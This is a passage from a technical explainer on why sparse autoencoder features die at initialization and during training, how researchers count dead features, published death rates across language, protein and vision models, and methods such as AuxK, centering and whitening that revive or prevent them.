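where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{N}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $\sqrt{N}$ and gives

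$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The formula no longer depends on the number of neurons, so it applies to any layer wide enough for the approximations to hold.

With $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives $\Phi(-4.26)$, or about 0.001%, so one would expect no dead features in a dictionary of 8,192. With $\gamma = 10$, it gives $\Phi(-0.426)$, or about 34%, which is more than 2,700 features. As $\gamma$ grows further, the rate approaches 50%, because about half of all random vectors point away from the mean.

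The bar is higher in a TopK SAE. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between features that the signals can hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ features come out on top for every input. A feature has to reach the shift of the $k$-th highest one. In a dictionary of $D$ features, that bar lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/D)$ standard deviations above the average shift, and the signal can again add up to $C$ of its own standard deviations. The share of features that never rank is then

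$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k = 64$ and $D = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. With $\gamma = 10$, the formula gives a dead feature rate of $\Phi(1.994)$, or about 98%. Fewer than 200 features would ever activate, although the SAE selects 64 of them on every input. The 98% already includes the 34% that are dead by ReLU.

| Outlier ratio $\gamma$ | Negative on all 100,000 inputs | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
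|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The table has no TopK figure for $\gamma = 1$ because the second formula relies on a nearly fixed ranking and is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

The results depend somewhat on sample size. At $\gamma = 10$, the first formula gives about 35% for 10,000 inputs and 32% for a million, because a larger sample contains more extreme signals.

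### How well the formulas hold up

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data. They built 50-dimensional activation vectors from 100 true features, with five present at a time, and added a constant to one dimension. Raising the constant raised $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50. The number of dead features rose with every increase, and the share dead by ReLU stayed close to the predicted curve. When they held the mean fixed and changed the spread, the death rates fell on the same curves, so death rates depend on the ratio rather than on the mean alone. Because the researchers controlled $\gamma$, these tests show that a large ratio causes death at initialization.

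They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. They compared $\gamma$ with the death rates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the layers in the same order. It was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They normalized each activation vector before measuring $\gamma$, because differences in length between tokens' vectors inflate $\sigma$ without changing which features rank highest. Normalizing makes a large difference for some models. Without it, the correlation for DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61.

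A rank correlation shows that layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead features, but it doesn't test the predicted percentages. Two layers allow a rough check. A layer of AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and layer 9 of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15. For 64 active features out of 8,192, the second formula predicts that 98.4% of features are dead, and SAEs on both layers started with about 98% dead.

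The first formula predicts too many dead features when signals have heavy tails, that is, when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In ESM3 and a smaller protein model, ESM2-650M, some layers with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer features dead by ReLU than predicted. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations, not the 4.3 used in the formula. According to the formula, a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead, but a few inputs activate it in that layer. Using 8.0 for $C$ would lower the predicted rate at $\gamma = 10$ from 34% to 21%.

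The formulas describe an SAE at initialization, with random encoder vectors and no correction for the mean. Subtracting the mean activation vector before encoding removes the shift, which prevents nearly all of these deaths. The formulas don't predict how many features will be dead after training. The SAEs on AlphaFold3 and ESM3 started with the same share of dead features, but after equal training 98% were dead in the first and 83% in the second. The raw mean vector was about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, and training has to fit the SAE's offset to the mean's actual length, which the ratio doesn't measure.

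### When activity is confined to a few directions

Features can also be dead at initialization when the mean is zero. Suppose all the variation in a layer lies along a single direction $u$, so that every activation vector is $tu$ for some number $t$. The pre-activation of feature $i$ is then $t\,(e_i \cdot u)$. The $k$ largest pre-activations belong to the features most aligned with $u$ when $t$ is positive and to those most opposed to $u$ when $t$ is negative, so at most $2k$ features can ever be active. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 features, at least 98.4% of the features are dead because TopK never selects them, even though half of all pre-activations are positive on any input.

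Evo1, a model of genomes, comes close to this extreme. In the layer that Simon and colleagues studied, 4 of 4,096 directions accounted for 99% of the variance. After they removed the mean, no features were dead by ReLU, but 73% were still dead by TopK. The pre-activations of live features had a median variance 2.9 times that of dead ones. Variance did not fully determine which features died, because a feature can vary a lot and still die if it always peaks on the same inputs as a stronger feature. When the researchers gradually evened out the variance across directions, the death rate fell steadily to zero, which is good evidence that the uneven variance caused the deaths.

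Evo1 is an extreme case, but early layers of four other models showed the same problem, with 21–26% of features dead after centering. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report a milder version in language models. They measure the effective rank of the output of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer uses. To compute it, they divide each singular value (the spread of the activity along one principal direction) by the sum of all the singular values, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. Equal singular values in 100 directions give an effective rank of 100, while two directions with singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

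Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. (Simon and colleagues calculate effective rank from squared singular values, which gives 1.38 in the example above, so their percentages are not comparable with these.) Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions per layer. The death rates below are for dictionaries of 32,768 features.

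| Layer and activity | Effective rank | 32 active per input | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

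In each layer, far more features died on the attention output than on the residual stream. But effective rank cannot fully explain the deaths. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active features their death rates were 46% and 0.3%. Differences in the mean may also have contributed, because the SAEs started with all their biases at zero. Wang and colleagues describe a strong correlation and say the causal mechanism is unresolved. The experiment on Evo1 shows that concentrated variance can kill features, but Evo1's activity is far more concentrated than that of an attention output in Llama.

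### Death during training

Features that are alive at the start can also die later. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs had a larger share of features that stopped activating at some point in training. According to Simon and colleagues, Gao's group also centered its activations, so a large mean probably does not explain the high death rates the group saw without preventive measures.

Large updates are one reason some features never activate. By the gradient formula above, a step of plain gradient descent on an input $x$ changes the encoder vector by a multiple of $x$, so it changes the pre-activation on any other input $y$ by a multiple of $x \cdot y$. When $\gamma$ is large, all inputs lie close to the mean, and $x \cdot y$ is about $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ for every pair. One step therefore moves the pre-activation in the same direction on every input, and a big enough step can stop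 the feature from activating on any of them.

Norton's experiments fit this reasoning. Norton trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations after raising $\gamma$ to four and eight times its original value, with a learning rate of 0.001. Most of the features that were dead at the end of training had been alive at the start, and most of those died within the first 50 steps. A large ratio can therefore kill features during training as well as before it.

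The number of inputs to a feature may matter too. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate, but the changes can add up across inputs. With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a single step could move the pre-activation by about 4. To test step size, Norton divided the learning rate by 49 for one layer of 64 units in agents playing the video game Breakout. Between 36 and 46 units survived, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate. Norton considers the evidence for this effect weaker than that for the effect of $\gamma$.

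Simon and colleagues also list high learning rates as a cause, but their evidence is inconsistent. They claim in their appendix that the learning rate alone raised the share of dead features on synthetic data from near zero to over 90%, whether or not they centered the data. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, less than 6% of features died on centered data at every learning rate they tried.

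A feature can also get an unusually large update when it activates after a long time inactive. By then, Adam's running averages of the gradient ($m$) and the squared gradient ($v$) have decayed towards zero. A new gradient $g$ raises $m$ to $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ to about $0.032g$, so the weight changes by about three times the learning rate, compared with about one times the learning rate under a steady gradient. RMSProp's update is even larger because it doesn't average the gradient.

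In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, neurons in classifiers trained on raw images kept dying under Adam and RMSProp, but not under SGD with momentum. RMSProp doesn't move silent neurons, so the deaths under it suggest that the jumps do more damage than the drift. By Adam's equations, momentum decays while a feature is inactive, although Wang and colleagues describe the problem as momentum accumulating during that time. They found that SparseAdam, which updates a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active, substantially reduced feature deaths in large SAEs.

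In TopK SAEs with a large $\gamma$, some features die while others revive. At first, the features aligned with the mean activate on every input and grow strong enough to reconstruct the mean. Their activations later shrink, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top $k$, so features that were dead by TopK can enter it. The same downward pressure pushes some live features below zero, making them dead by ReLU. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic tests, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals at $\gamma = 20$ and nearly all at $\gamma = 30$. The number of dead features can therefore stay almost constant even though the set of dead features changes.

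Strong sparsity penalties kill features even when none start out dead. While a feature is active, an L1 penalty pushes its pre-activation down with a constant force $\lambda$, and the reconstruction error pushes it up with a force of $2\,d_i \cdot r$. If the penalty is stronger on average, the pre-activation eventually falls below zero. Both forces then disappear, so a feature that no longer activates on any input stays dead. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on centered activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the strongest L1 penalty they tried, about 80% of the features died, although none were dead from the mean's effect at the start.

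Choosing a small $k$ has a similar effect. In the Llama SAEs, cutting the number of active features from 128 to 32 raised the death rate in every row of the table. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead features took much longer to recover in SAEs with a lower $k$, and that some of those SAEs never fully recovered.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, also found more dead features when only about 15 features were active per input, despite an extra loss term meant to revive dead ones. Many of these features still activated occasionally, but too rarely to appear in the window used to count dead features.

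## How are dead features counted, and how many are there?

Researchers cannot test a feature on every possible input, so they call it dead if it does not activate on any input in a sample. A feature that activates on one token in a million will probably look dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens and alive in a sample of 10 million. Recent papers use samples of both sizes, so their dead feature rates are not always comparable.

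### What silence in a sample shows

Suppose a feature activates on a fraction $f$ of all tokens, and the tokens in the sample are independent of one another. The chance that it stays silent on one token is $1 - f$, so the chance that it stays silent on all $n$ tokens is

$$(1 - f)^n \approx e^{-fn}.$$

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a feature that activates on average on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never activating. The chance falls to 5% for a feature that activates on three tokens in 10 million, and to about 1 in 22,000 for a feature that activates on one token in a million.

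Setting the chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives an upper bound of $\ln 20 / n$, or about $3/n$. If a feature does not activate on any of 10 million tokens, we can say with 95% confidence that it activates on fewer than about 3 tokens in 10 million, but we cannot conclude that it never activates.

The bound applies to a single feature, but large dictionaries have millions. If a million features each activated on an average of 3 tokens in every 10 million, about 50,000 of them would by chance not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens and would be counted as dead.

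### Tokens from the same text

Tokens from the same text are not independent. A feature for beekeeping might activate on dozens of tokens in an article about bees and on none in thousands of other articles. A sample of a million tokens therefore offers fewer than a million independent chances to observe the feature activate.

Suppose a feature activates on about $m$ tokens in each document where it activates at all. The expected number of such documents in the sample is $fn/m$. If the documents are independent, the probability that the feature never activates in the sample is about $e^{-fn/m}$, and the upper bound on $f$ becomes $3m/n$. With $m = 50$ and no activations in 10 million tokens, the bound is about 15 in a million, which is 50 times higher than the bound for independent tokens.

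Gao and colleagues cut their text into contexts of 64 tokens, so 10 million tokens make up about 156,000 contexts. In the worst case, a feature activates on every token of a context or on none. If it never activates in the 10 million tokens, that then rules out frequencies above about 2 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the contexts are independent, although contexts from the same document are not.

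The problem could be worse for the protein models that Simon and colleagues studied. They count dead features on 100,000 held-out examples and assume these are approximately independent. If the examples came from whole proteins of 300 amino acids, with one token per amino acid, the sample would contain only about 330 proteins. A feature for a family that makes up less than 1% of proteins could easily not activate in that sample by chance. But the researchers found that dead feature rates levelled off at around 100,000 examples for every kind of data they tried, so a somewhat larger sample would probably not have changed their results much.

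The number of features that appear dead depends on the sample's content as well as its size. A feature for Arabic script will look dead in a sample of English text. For vision models, Simon and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs, so some of the features they counted as dead might activate on other images.

### The samples that researchers use

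The table below converts several definitions into the highest frequency that a "dead" feature could have, at 95% confidence and with independent inputs.

| Source | Criterion for a dead or inactive feature | Highest compatible frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, after training | No activation on 100,000 held-out examples | 1 in 33,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, during training | No activation on the last 256,000 examples | 1 in 85,000 |
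| *SynthSAEBench* | No activation on 1 million samples | 1 in 330,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | At most 10 activations on 10 million datapoints | 1 in 590,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | No activation on 10 million tokens | 1 in 3.3 million |

Gao and colleagues took their criterion for dead features from Templeton and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also uses a window of 10 million.

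Cunningham and colleagues count a feature as active only if it activates more than 10 times. A feature that activates on one token in a million would fail this test about 58% of the time. The same feature would almost never count as dead under Gao and colleagues' criterion, which uses a sample of the same size.

The sample size needed depends on the dictionary. If $k$ out of $D$ features are active on each input, the average feature is active on a fraction $k/D$ of inputs. Simon and colleagues usually have 64 active features out of 8,192, so their average feature is active on 1 in 128 inputs. A feature likely to be missed in 100,000 examples is at least 260 times rarer than the average feature, so a sample of that size is large enough to find most features that are active often.

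The same sample would be too small for a very large dictionary. If 64 out of 16 million features are active on each token, the average feature is active on 1 token in 250,000. Even if every feature were alive and active at that rate, each would have a 67% chance of never activating in 100,000 tokens, so researchers would count about two thirds of the dictionary as dead. With 10 million tokens, they would count almost none as dead.

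The SAE's weights change during training, so a feature can stop activating partway through the window and still be counted as alive. With a 10-million-token window, this happens to a feature that stopped activating 9 million tokens ago. Gao and colleagues use a window of that size with batches of 131,072 tokens, so it covers about 76 training steps. Simon and colleagues use a window of 256,000 examples with batches of 4,096, so theirs covers about 63 steps. The two windows cover a similar number of steps, although one has about 40 times as many tokens.

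### Dead features and rare ones

A feature that activates once in 5 million tokens may be as useless as one that never activates, or it may be a good detector of something very rare. In a language model, researchers can't tell which just from how often the feature activates, because they don't know how often the true features occur.

*SynthSAEBench* uses synthetic data containing 16,384 true features, whose frequencies are known because they were chosen. The most common is present in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%, or 500 samples in a million. Because the samples are independent, a learned feature that never activates on a million of them probably has a frequency below 3 in a million. That would make it more than 150 times rarer than the rarest true feature, so it can't reliably detect any of them.

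Many of these "dead" features did activate occasionally outside the window, so they weren't dead by the strict definition, but they were almost useless. The paper's interpretation is that training had settled on a poor solution.

The number of dead features also depended on the type of SAE. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input from the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features as well as from all 4,096. SAEs with an L1 penalty had no problem with dead features as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

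Rare features can also make up most of a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that 4% of the features in their main dictionary were dead and another 7% were extremely rare. In an independent replication from 2023, also on a one-layer language model, no features were dead, but about 60% activated on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. These rare features formed a cluster clearly separate from the more common ones. Removing them lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

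Nearly all the rare features in the replication had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average direction was above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The features therefore responded to nearly the same thing, but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions, so they added different vectors to the reconstruction.

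This makes a count of dead features less stable. On one input that was extreme in the shared direction, 95% of the rare features activated at once. Most of the cluster could therefore count as dead or alive depending on whether a small sample includes such an input.

It is unclear why the cluster forms. A second SAE, trained from a different random starting point, had a cluster with almost the same encoder direction, so the direction probably reflects something in the language model. But when training kept the encoder weights at right angles to that direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

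In the replication, the rare features became more common after about 1.6 billion tokens of training. By 2 billion tokens, most of them activated on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens. This doesn't fit well with one proposed explanation, that the L1 penalty is slowly killing the rare features, because they should then become rarer over time.

With the same training settings, an SAE on a two-layer model had dead features and few extremely rare ones. It also used the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activity, so the number of layers may not be the reason. Unused slots can therefore appear as dead features in one SAE and as rare features in another, and a count of dead features leaves out the rare ones.

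Some live features also activate too rarely to be described automatically. Cunningham and colleagues recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 fragments. A feature that activates on one token in a million would count as alive in most samples of 10 million tokens, but it would activate on only about 3 of the fragments' 3.2 million tokens, too few to get a description.

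### Published rates

Published rates of dead features range from almost 0% to over 95%. The table gives examples, with the dictionary size and number of inputs sampled for each.

| Model | Source | Slots | Active per input | Sample | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (language) | Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | 64 | 100,000 | Near 0% |
| AlphaFold3 (protein structure) | Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | 64 | 100,000 | 72% |
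| ESM3 (protein), different layers | Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | 64 | 100,000 | 20–80% |
| DINOv2-L (vision), JumpReLU SAE | Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | About 64 | 100,000 | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (images), JumpReLU SAE | Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | About 64 | 100,000 | 68% |
| Pythia-70M (language) | *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs* | 16,384 | 32 | 10 million | At most 0.02% |
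| GPT-4 (language) | Gao and colleagues | 16 million | – | 10 million | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (language) | Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | – | 10 million | 65% |

(A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless the pre-activation exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature.)

The dead feature rates for GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 come from SAEs with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses, so the difference must come from the activation vectors. The outlier ratio explains much of this difference. A single rate for a whole model can be misleading. In ESM3, more than 80% of features were dead in the early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

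The dead-feature rate for AlphaFold3 is uncertain. Simon and colleagues report 72% in their main comparison, but the 98% mentioned in the previous section comes from their appendix on how features recover during training. They do not explain the difference, but the amount of training, the learning rate or the use of an auxiliary loss could account for it, because all three affect how many features are dead at the end of training.

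Learning rates also affect the other results. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs at several learning rates and reported the one with the lowest reconstruction error. The dead feature rate often differed widely between learning rates, so another researcher using the same model and dictionary size could get a different result.

SAEs on language models can also have many dead features, though the table might suggest that the problem mainly affects models of proteins and images. Up to 90% of features were dead in Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, and 90% were dead in an SAE on one attention output in Llama-3.1-8B. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, but their dictionaries had only 8,192 slots.

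The 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is from 2024, and its SAE was about twice the size of the one for GPT-4. The two teams also used different training methods, so the difference between 65% and 7% doesn't show that Claude's activity was harder to model than GPT-4's.

### From a rate to a usable size

If a fraction $\delta$ of a dictionary's $D$ features are dead, the number of live features is

$$D_{\text{live}} = D\,(1 - \delta).$$

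A dictionary with 32,000 slots and 70% dead features has 9,600 live ones. At the same death rate, a dictionary would need about 107,000 slots to have 32,000 live features, and more if the death rate rises with dictionary size.

A dictionary with a larger nominal size can have fewer live features. The SAE on GPT-4 had half as many slots as the SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, but it had about 15 million live features, compared with 12 million for the Sonnet SAE.

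Even within one model, SAEs with the same number of slots can have very different numbers of live features. With 8,192 slots, an SAE trained on a layer of ESM3 has about 6,550 live features if 20% are dead, and about 1,640 if 80% are dead. If the SAE with more dead features reconstructs its layer's activity less accurately, one reason may be that it has only a quarter as many live features. A researcher who looked only at the nominal sizes might conclude that the layer itself was more complex.

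The share of dead features also affects estimates of superposition, as with the ratios for Claude 3 Sonnet in the first section. The AlphaFold3 layer has 384 dimensions, so a dictionary of 8,192 features has about 21 per dimension. With 72% of them dead, about 2,300 are live, or 6 per dimension. With 98% dead, only about 160 are live, fewer than one for every two dimensions. That would be too few to span the layer's space, let alone show superposition in it.

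Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with the MLP layers of small language models. In one example, the dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half were active enough to interpret, which left fewer usable features than neurons. On the residual stream, dictionaries could be at least four times as wide as the layer before dead features appeared.

The number of live features is an upper limit on how many different things a dictionary represents. In the replication with the cluster of rare features, 0% of the features were dead, but about 60% contributed almost nothing. At that rate, a dictionary of 10,000 features would have closer to 4,000 usable ones.

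Two dictionaries can also differ in how often their live features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compares public SAEs for Pythia-70M, which have 32,768 slots and 16 active features per input, with SAEs that have 16,384 slots and 32 active features. Their reconstruction errors were similar. The public SAEs left 12.5% of the variance unexplained on layer 3 and 14.8% on layer 4, while the smaller SAEs left about 11% and about 15.5%. But the average feature in the public SAEs is active a quarter as often, so a sample has to be about four times as large to test them equally well for dead features.

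Simon and colleagues tested how much adding dictionary slots helps on ESM3, where many features die. They counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database could be identified accurately from at least one SAE feature. With 16 active features per input and no correction for the mean, the count was 61 with 2,048 slots, 69 with 4,096 and 73 with 8,192, so quadrupling the number of slots added only 12 concepts. In a similar SAE with 8,192 slots and 64 active features, only about 1,400 features were alive, fewer than the 2,048 slots in the smallest dictionary.

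## Can dead features be prevented or revived, and what is gained?

Researchers can often bring the number of dead features close to zero. Some methods revive dead features during training by giving them new weights or a gradient that the ordinary loss doesn't provide. Other methods change the SAE's starting weights, its inputs or its scoring rule so that fewer features die. How well a method works depends on why the features died, and a dictionary with more live features is not always more useful.

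### Resetting features or giving them a gradient

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, resets the weights of dead features at intervals during training, pointing each one towards an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. The feature then activates on that input and gets a gradient again. Resampling is less promising for layers with a high outlier ratio $\gamma$, where the mean activation vector is long compared with the variation around it. In those layers, all the inputs point in nearly the same direction, so a reset feature would activate on almost every input unless the SAE subtracts the mean.

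Ghost gradients leave the weights in place. The method builds an extra reconstruction from the dead features and trains them on its error. It uses the exponential of the pre-activation instead of the activation, so even a feature with a negative pre-activation gets some gradient. But the exponential shrinks quickly, from 0.61 for a pre-activation of −0.5 to 0.00005 for −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did not fix deaths from a large mean in their ReLU SAEs. The method did help somewhat with features that died during training.

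AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert r - r' \rVert^2, \qquad r' = \sum_{i \in A} \text{ReLU}(h_i)\,d_i .$$

Here $r = x - x'$ is the error the live features leave, and $A$ is a set of dead features with the highest pre-activations on that input. The added term is smallest when these dead features reconstruct the error exactly. Simon and colleagues set the term's weight $\alpha$ to 1/32.

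AuxK can help features that are dead by TopK, but not those that are dead by ReLU, as the earlier example of a silent feature shows. The activation vector was (3, 1), the live features reconstructed (3, 0), and the silent feature had encoder and decoder vectors of (0, 1). Suppose its bias is −0.5 and its pre-activation, 0.5, is too low for the top $k$. AuxK then uses the feature to reconstruct half of the error. Raising the bias would reconstruct more, so training raises it, and the feature may eventually enter the top $k$. If the bias is −1.5, however, the pre-activation is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so AuxK gives the feature no gradient.

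### How dead features recover during training

Simon and colleagues tracked both kinds of dead feature through 2 million training steps on synthetic data. At $\gamma = 20$, the features dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, because the activations of live features shrank and left room in the top $k$. They revived about as quickly with AuxK as without it.

The features that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead at the end. These SAEs subtract a learned offset $b$ from the activation vector before encoding it, so the pre-activation is

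$$h_i = e_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i .$$

A dead feature's own weights get no gradient, so only a change in the offset $b$ can revive it. The constant part of $e_i \cdot (x - b)$ is $e_i \cdot (\mu - b)$, which is zero when $b$ equals the mean $\mu$. With the offset frozen, features dead by ReLU never recovered, while those dead by TopK recovered almost as they did when it was trained.

The offset learned the mean more slowly when $\gamma$ was larger. With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma = 20$, it had reached only about 90% after 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% by then, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

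A simple example shows why the offset is slow to train. Suppose the mean is 1,000 on one neuron and zero on the others, and Adam changes each weight by about 0.001 per step. The offset takes about a million steps to go from 0 to 1,000. A feature whose decoder column points along that neuron can produce the same 1,000 after only about a thousand steps, because its encoder weight multiplies an input of 1,000 and so only has to reach 1.

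Live features therefore learn the mean first. This leaves little of the mean in the error, which slows the offset even more. The offset reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when Simon and colleagues froze all the features, but only 87% after a million steps when the features were learning too.

The same thing happens in real models. After 100,000 steps, the offset had learned less than 0.3% of the mean in SAEs on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For AlphaFold3, the mean has a length of about 80,000 in 384 dimensions. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, Adam can move the offset by about 100 in each dimension over 100,000 steps, which is at most 1,960 in total, or 2.5% of the way to the mean. Even if the mean were spread evenly across the dimensions, the offset would need about 4 million steps to reach it.

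### Why AuxK prevents deaths but doesn't speed up the offset

AuxK reduced the number of features that were dead by ReLU, even though it gives them no gradient. Simon and colleagues explain that new features die while others are reviving, and that AuxK helps prevent these new deaths. It gives a gradient to features that have dropped out of the top $k$ but are still positive, which helps keep them above zero.

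At $\gamma = 20$, AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths, but at $\gamma = 30$ it prevented almost none. Most features that were dead by ReLU at this level had been dead from the start, so preventing new deaths could do little to reduce their number.

AuxK did not visibly change how fast the offset learned the mean at any $\gamma$ from 8 to 50. It doesn't affect either cause of the delay, since live features still reconstruct the mean first and the offset still has to move just as far to reach it.

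AuxK has mixed results at high $\gamma$, however. In one synthetic test at $\gamma = 40$, it brought the number of dead features close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another test at the same $\gamma$, with 8,192 features, more than 84% were dead at every learning rate except the highest. On real models, AuxK reduced the share of dead features on layer 24 of ESM3 from about 75% to 25%, but at least 75% of features were still dead in the worst models.

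### Choosing better starting weights

Mean-centering starts the offset at the mean instead of at zero, so there is no need to wait for training to move it there. The pre-activation is then $e_i \cdot (x - \mu) + b_i$, and no feature starts with a large constant shift. This adds no computation when the SAE is running.

Without any auxiliary loss, centering reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead features was still near zero at the end of training. Centering made little difference on GPT-2 and the Pythia language models because they already had few dead features.

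A few extreme values can make the arithmetic mean the wrong value to subtract. Suppose 99 tokens have a value of 10 on some neuron and one token has a value of 1,000. The mean is 19.9, so subtracting it moves the typical token from 10 to −9.9, and the constant shift is almost as large as before. Simon and colleagues instead subtract the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, which is 10 in this one-dimensional example.

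The method of centering mattered for 4 of the 19 models. In layer 20 of ModernBERT-Large, a language model, 34.5% of features were dead at the start without centering. Subtracting the mean raised this to 88.3%, while subtracting the geometric median instead lowered it to zero. An SAE can therefore have many dead features even if its data is centered.

Centering also worked for JumpReLU SAEs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the vision model DINOv2-L, where the death rate fell from more than 60% to zero. The rate also fell to zero on AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, but this means little because the SAEs were no longer sparse. More than 640 features were active on each input, instead of the intended 64.

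A related method sets each feature's encoder bias so that the feature initially activates on a chosen fraction of inputs. For example, suppose a feature's pre-activation is the sum of a constant part of −10 and a normally distributed varying part with a standard deviation of 1. The varying part exceeds 2.33 on 1% of inputs, so a bias of 7.67 makes the feature activate on those inputs, since −10 + 2.33 + 7.67 = 0. The bias compensates for the constant part but doesn't remove it. In a TopK SAE, the feature's pre-activation would also have to be among the k highest.

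Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with tied initialization, in which the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder but can then change separately. The gradient formulas suggest why tied initialization helps. A gradient descent step changes an active feature's pre-activation on input $x$ by a positive multiple of $d_i \cdot r$, where $r$ is the reconstruction error. Early in training, if the SAE reconstructs little of $x$, $r$ is close to $x$. With $d_i = e_i$, $d_i \cdot r$ is then close to $e_i \cdot x$, which is positive for an active feature if its bias is zero. The step therefore strengthens the feature on inputs that already activate it.

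If the decoder vector were random instead, the product would be negative about half the time, and the step would then weaken the feature. Tied initialization can therefore prevent some deaths early in training. It doesn't reduce the number of features dead at the start, which depends only on the encoder.

### When a few directions dominate

Centering is not enough to prevent dead features in Evo1, where a few directions contain nearly all the variance. With centering, 73% of features were dead at the start of training, and about 58% were still dead at the end.

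Whitening addresses this by rotating the activation vectors so that their principal directions become separate coordinates, then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has the same variance, so no group of features has an advantage in the TopK selection. Simon and colleagues found no dead features at initialization on any whitened layer, including Evo1's. They tested untrained SAEs, so the result doesn't show that SAEs would have no dead features after training on whitened data.

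Whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10,000 and another has a variance of 1. Before whitening, an error of 1 adds the same amount to the loss in either direction. After whitening, the same error adds 1/10,000 as much in the first direction as in the second, so training gives much more weight to directions that originally had low variance. Whether this is desirable depends on which directions carry the useful information.

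Partial whitening may be enough. Simon and colleagues raised each variance to the power $1 - \alpha$ (a different $\alpha$ from the one in AuxK), so $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ whitens it fully. Evo1's dead features disappeared at about $\alpha = 0.6$. In the example above, that would reduce the ratio between the two variances from 10,000 to about 40, while full whitening would reduce it to 1. Rescaling each neuron separately, without rotating the data first, only reduced the death rate from 73% to 49%.

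Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when a layer's effective rank is below about 2% of its dimensions. But of the eight layers they list below that level, three had 2.3% dead features or fewer after centering alone, so it seems better to treat a low effective rank as a warning and check the death rate directly.

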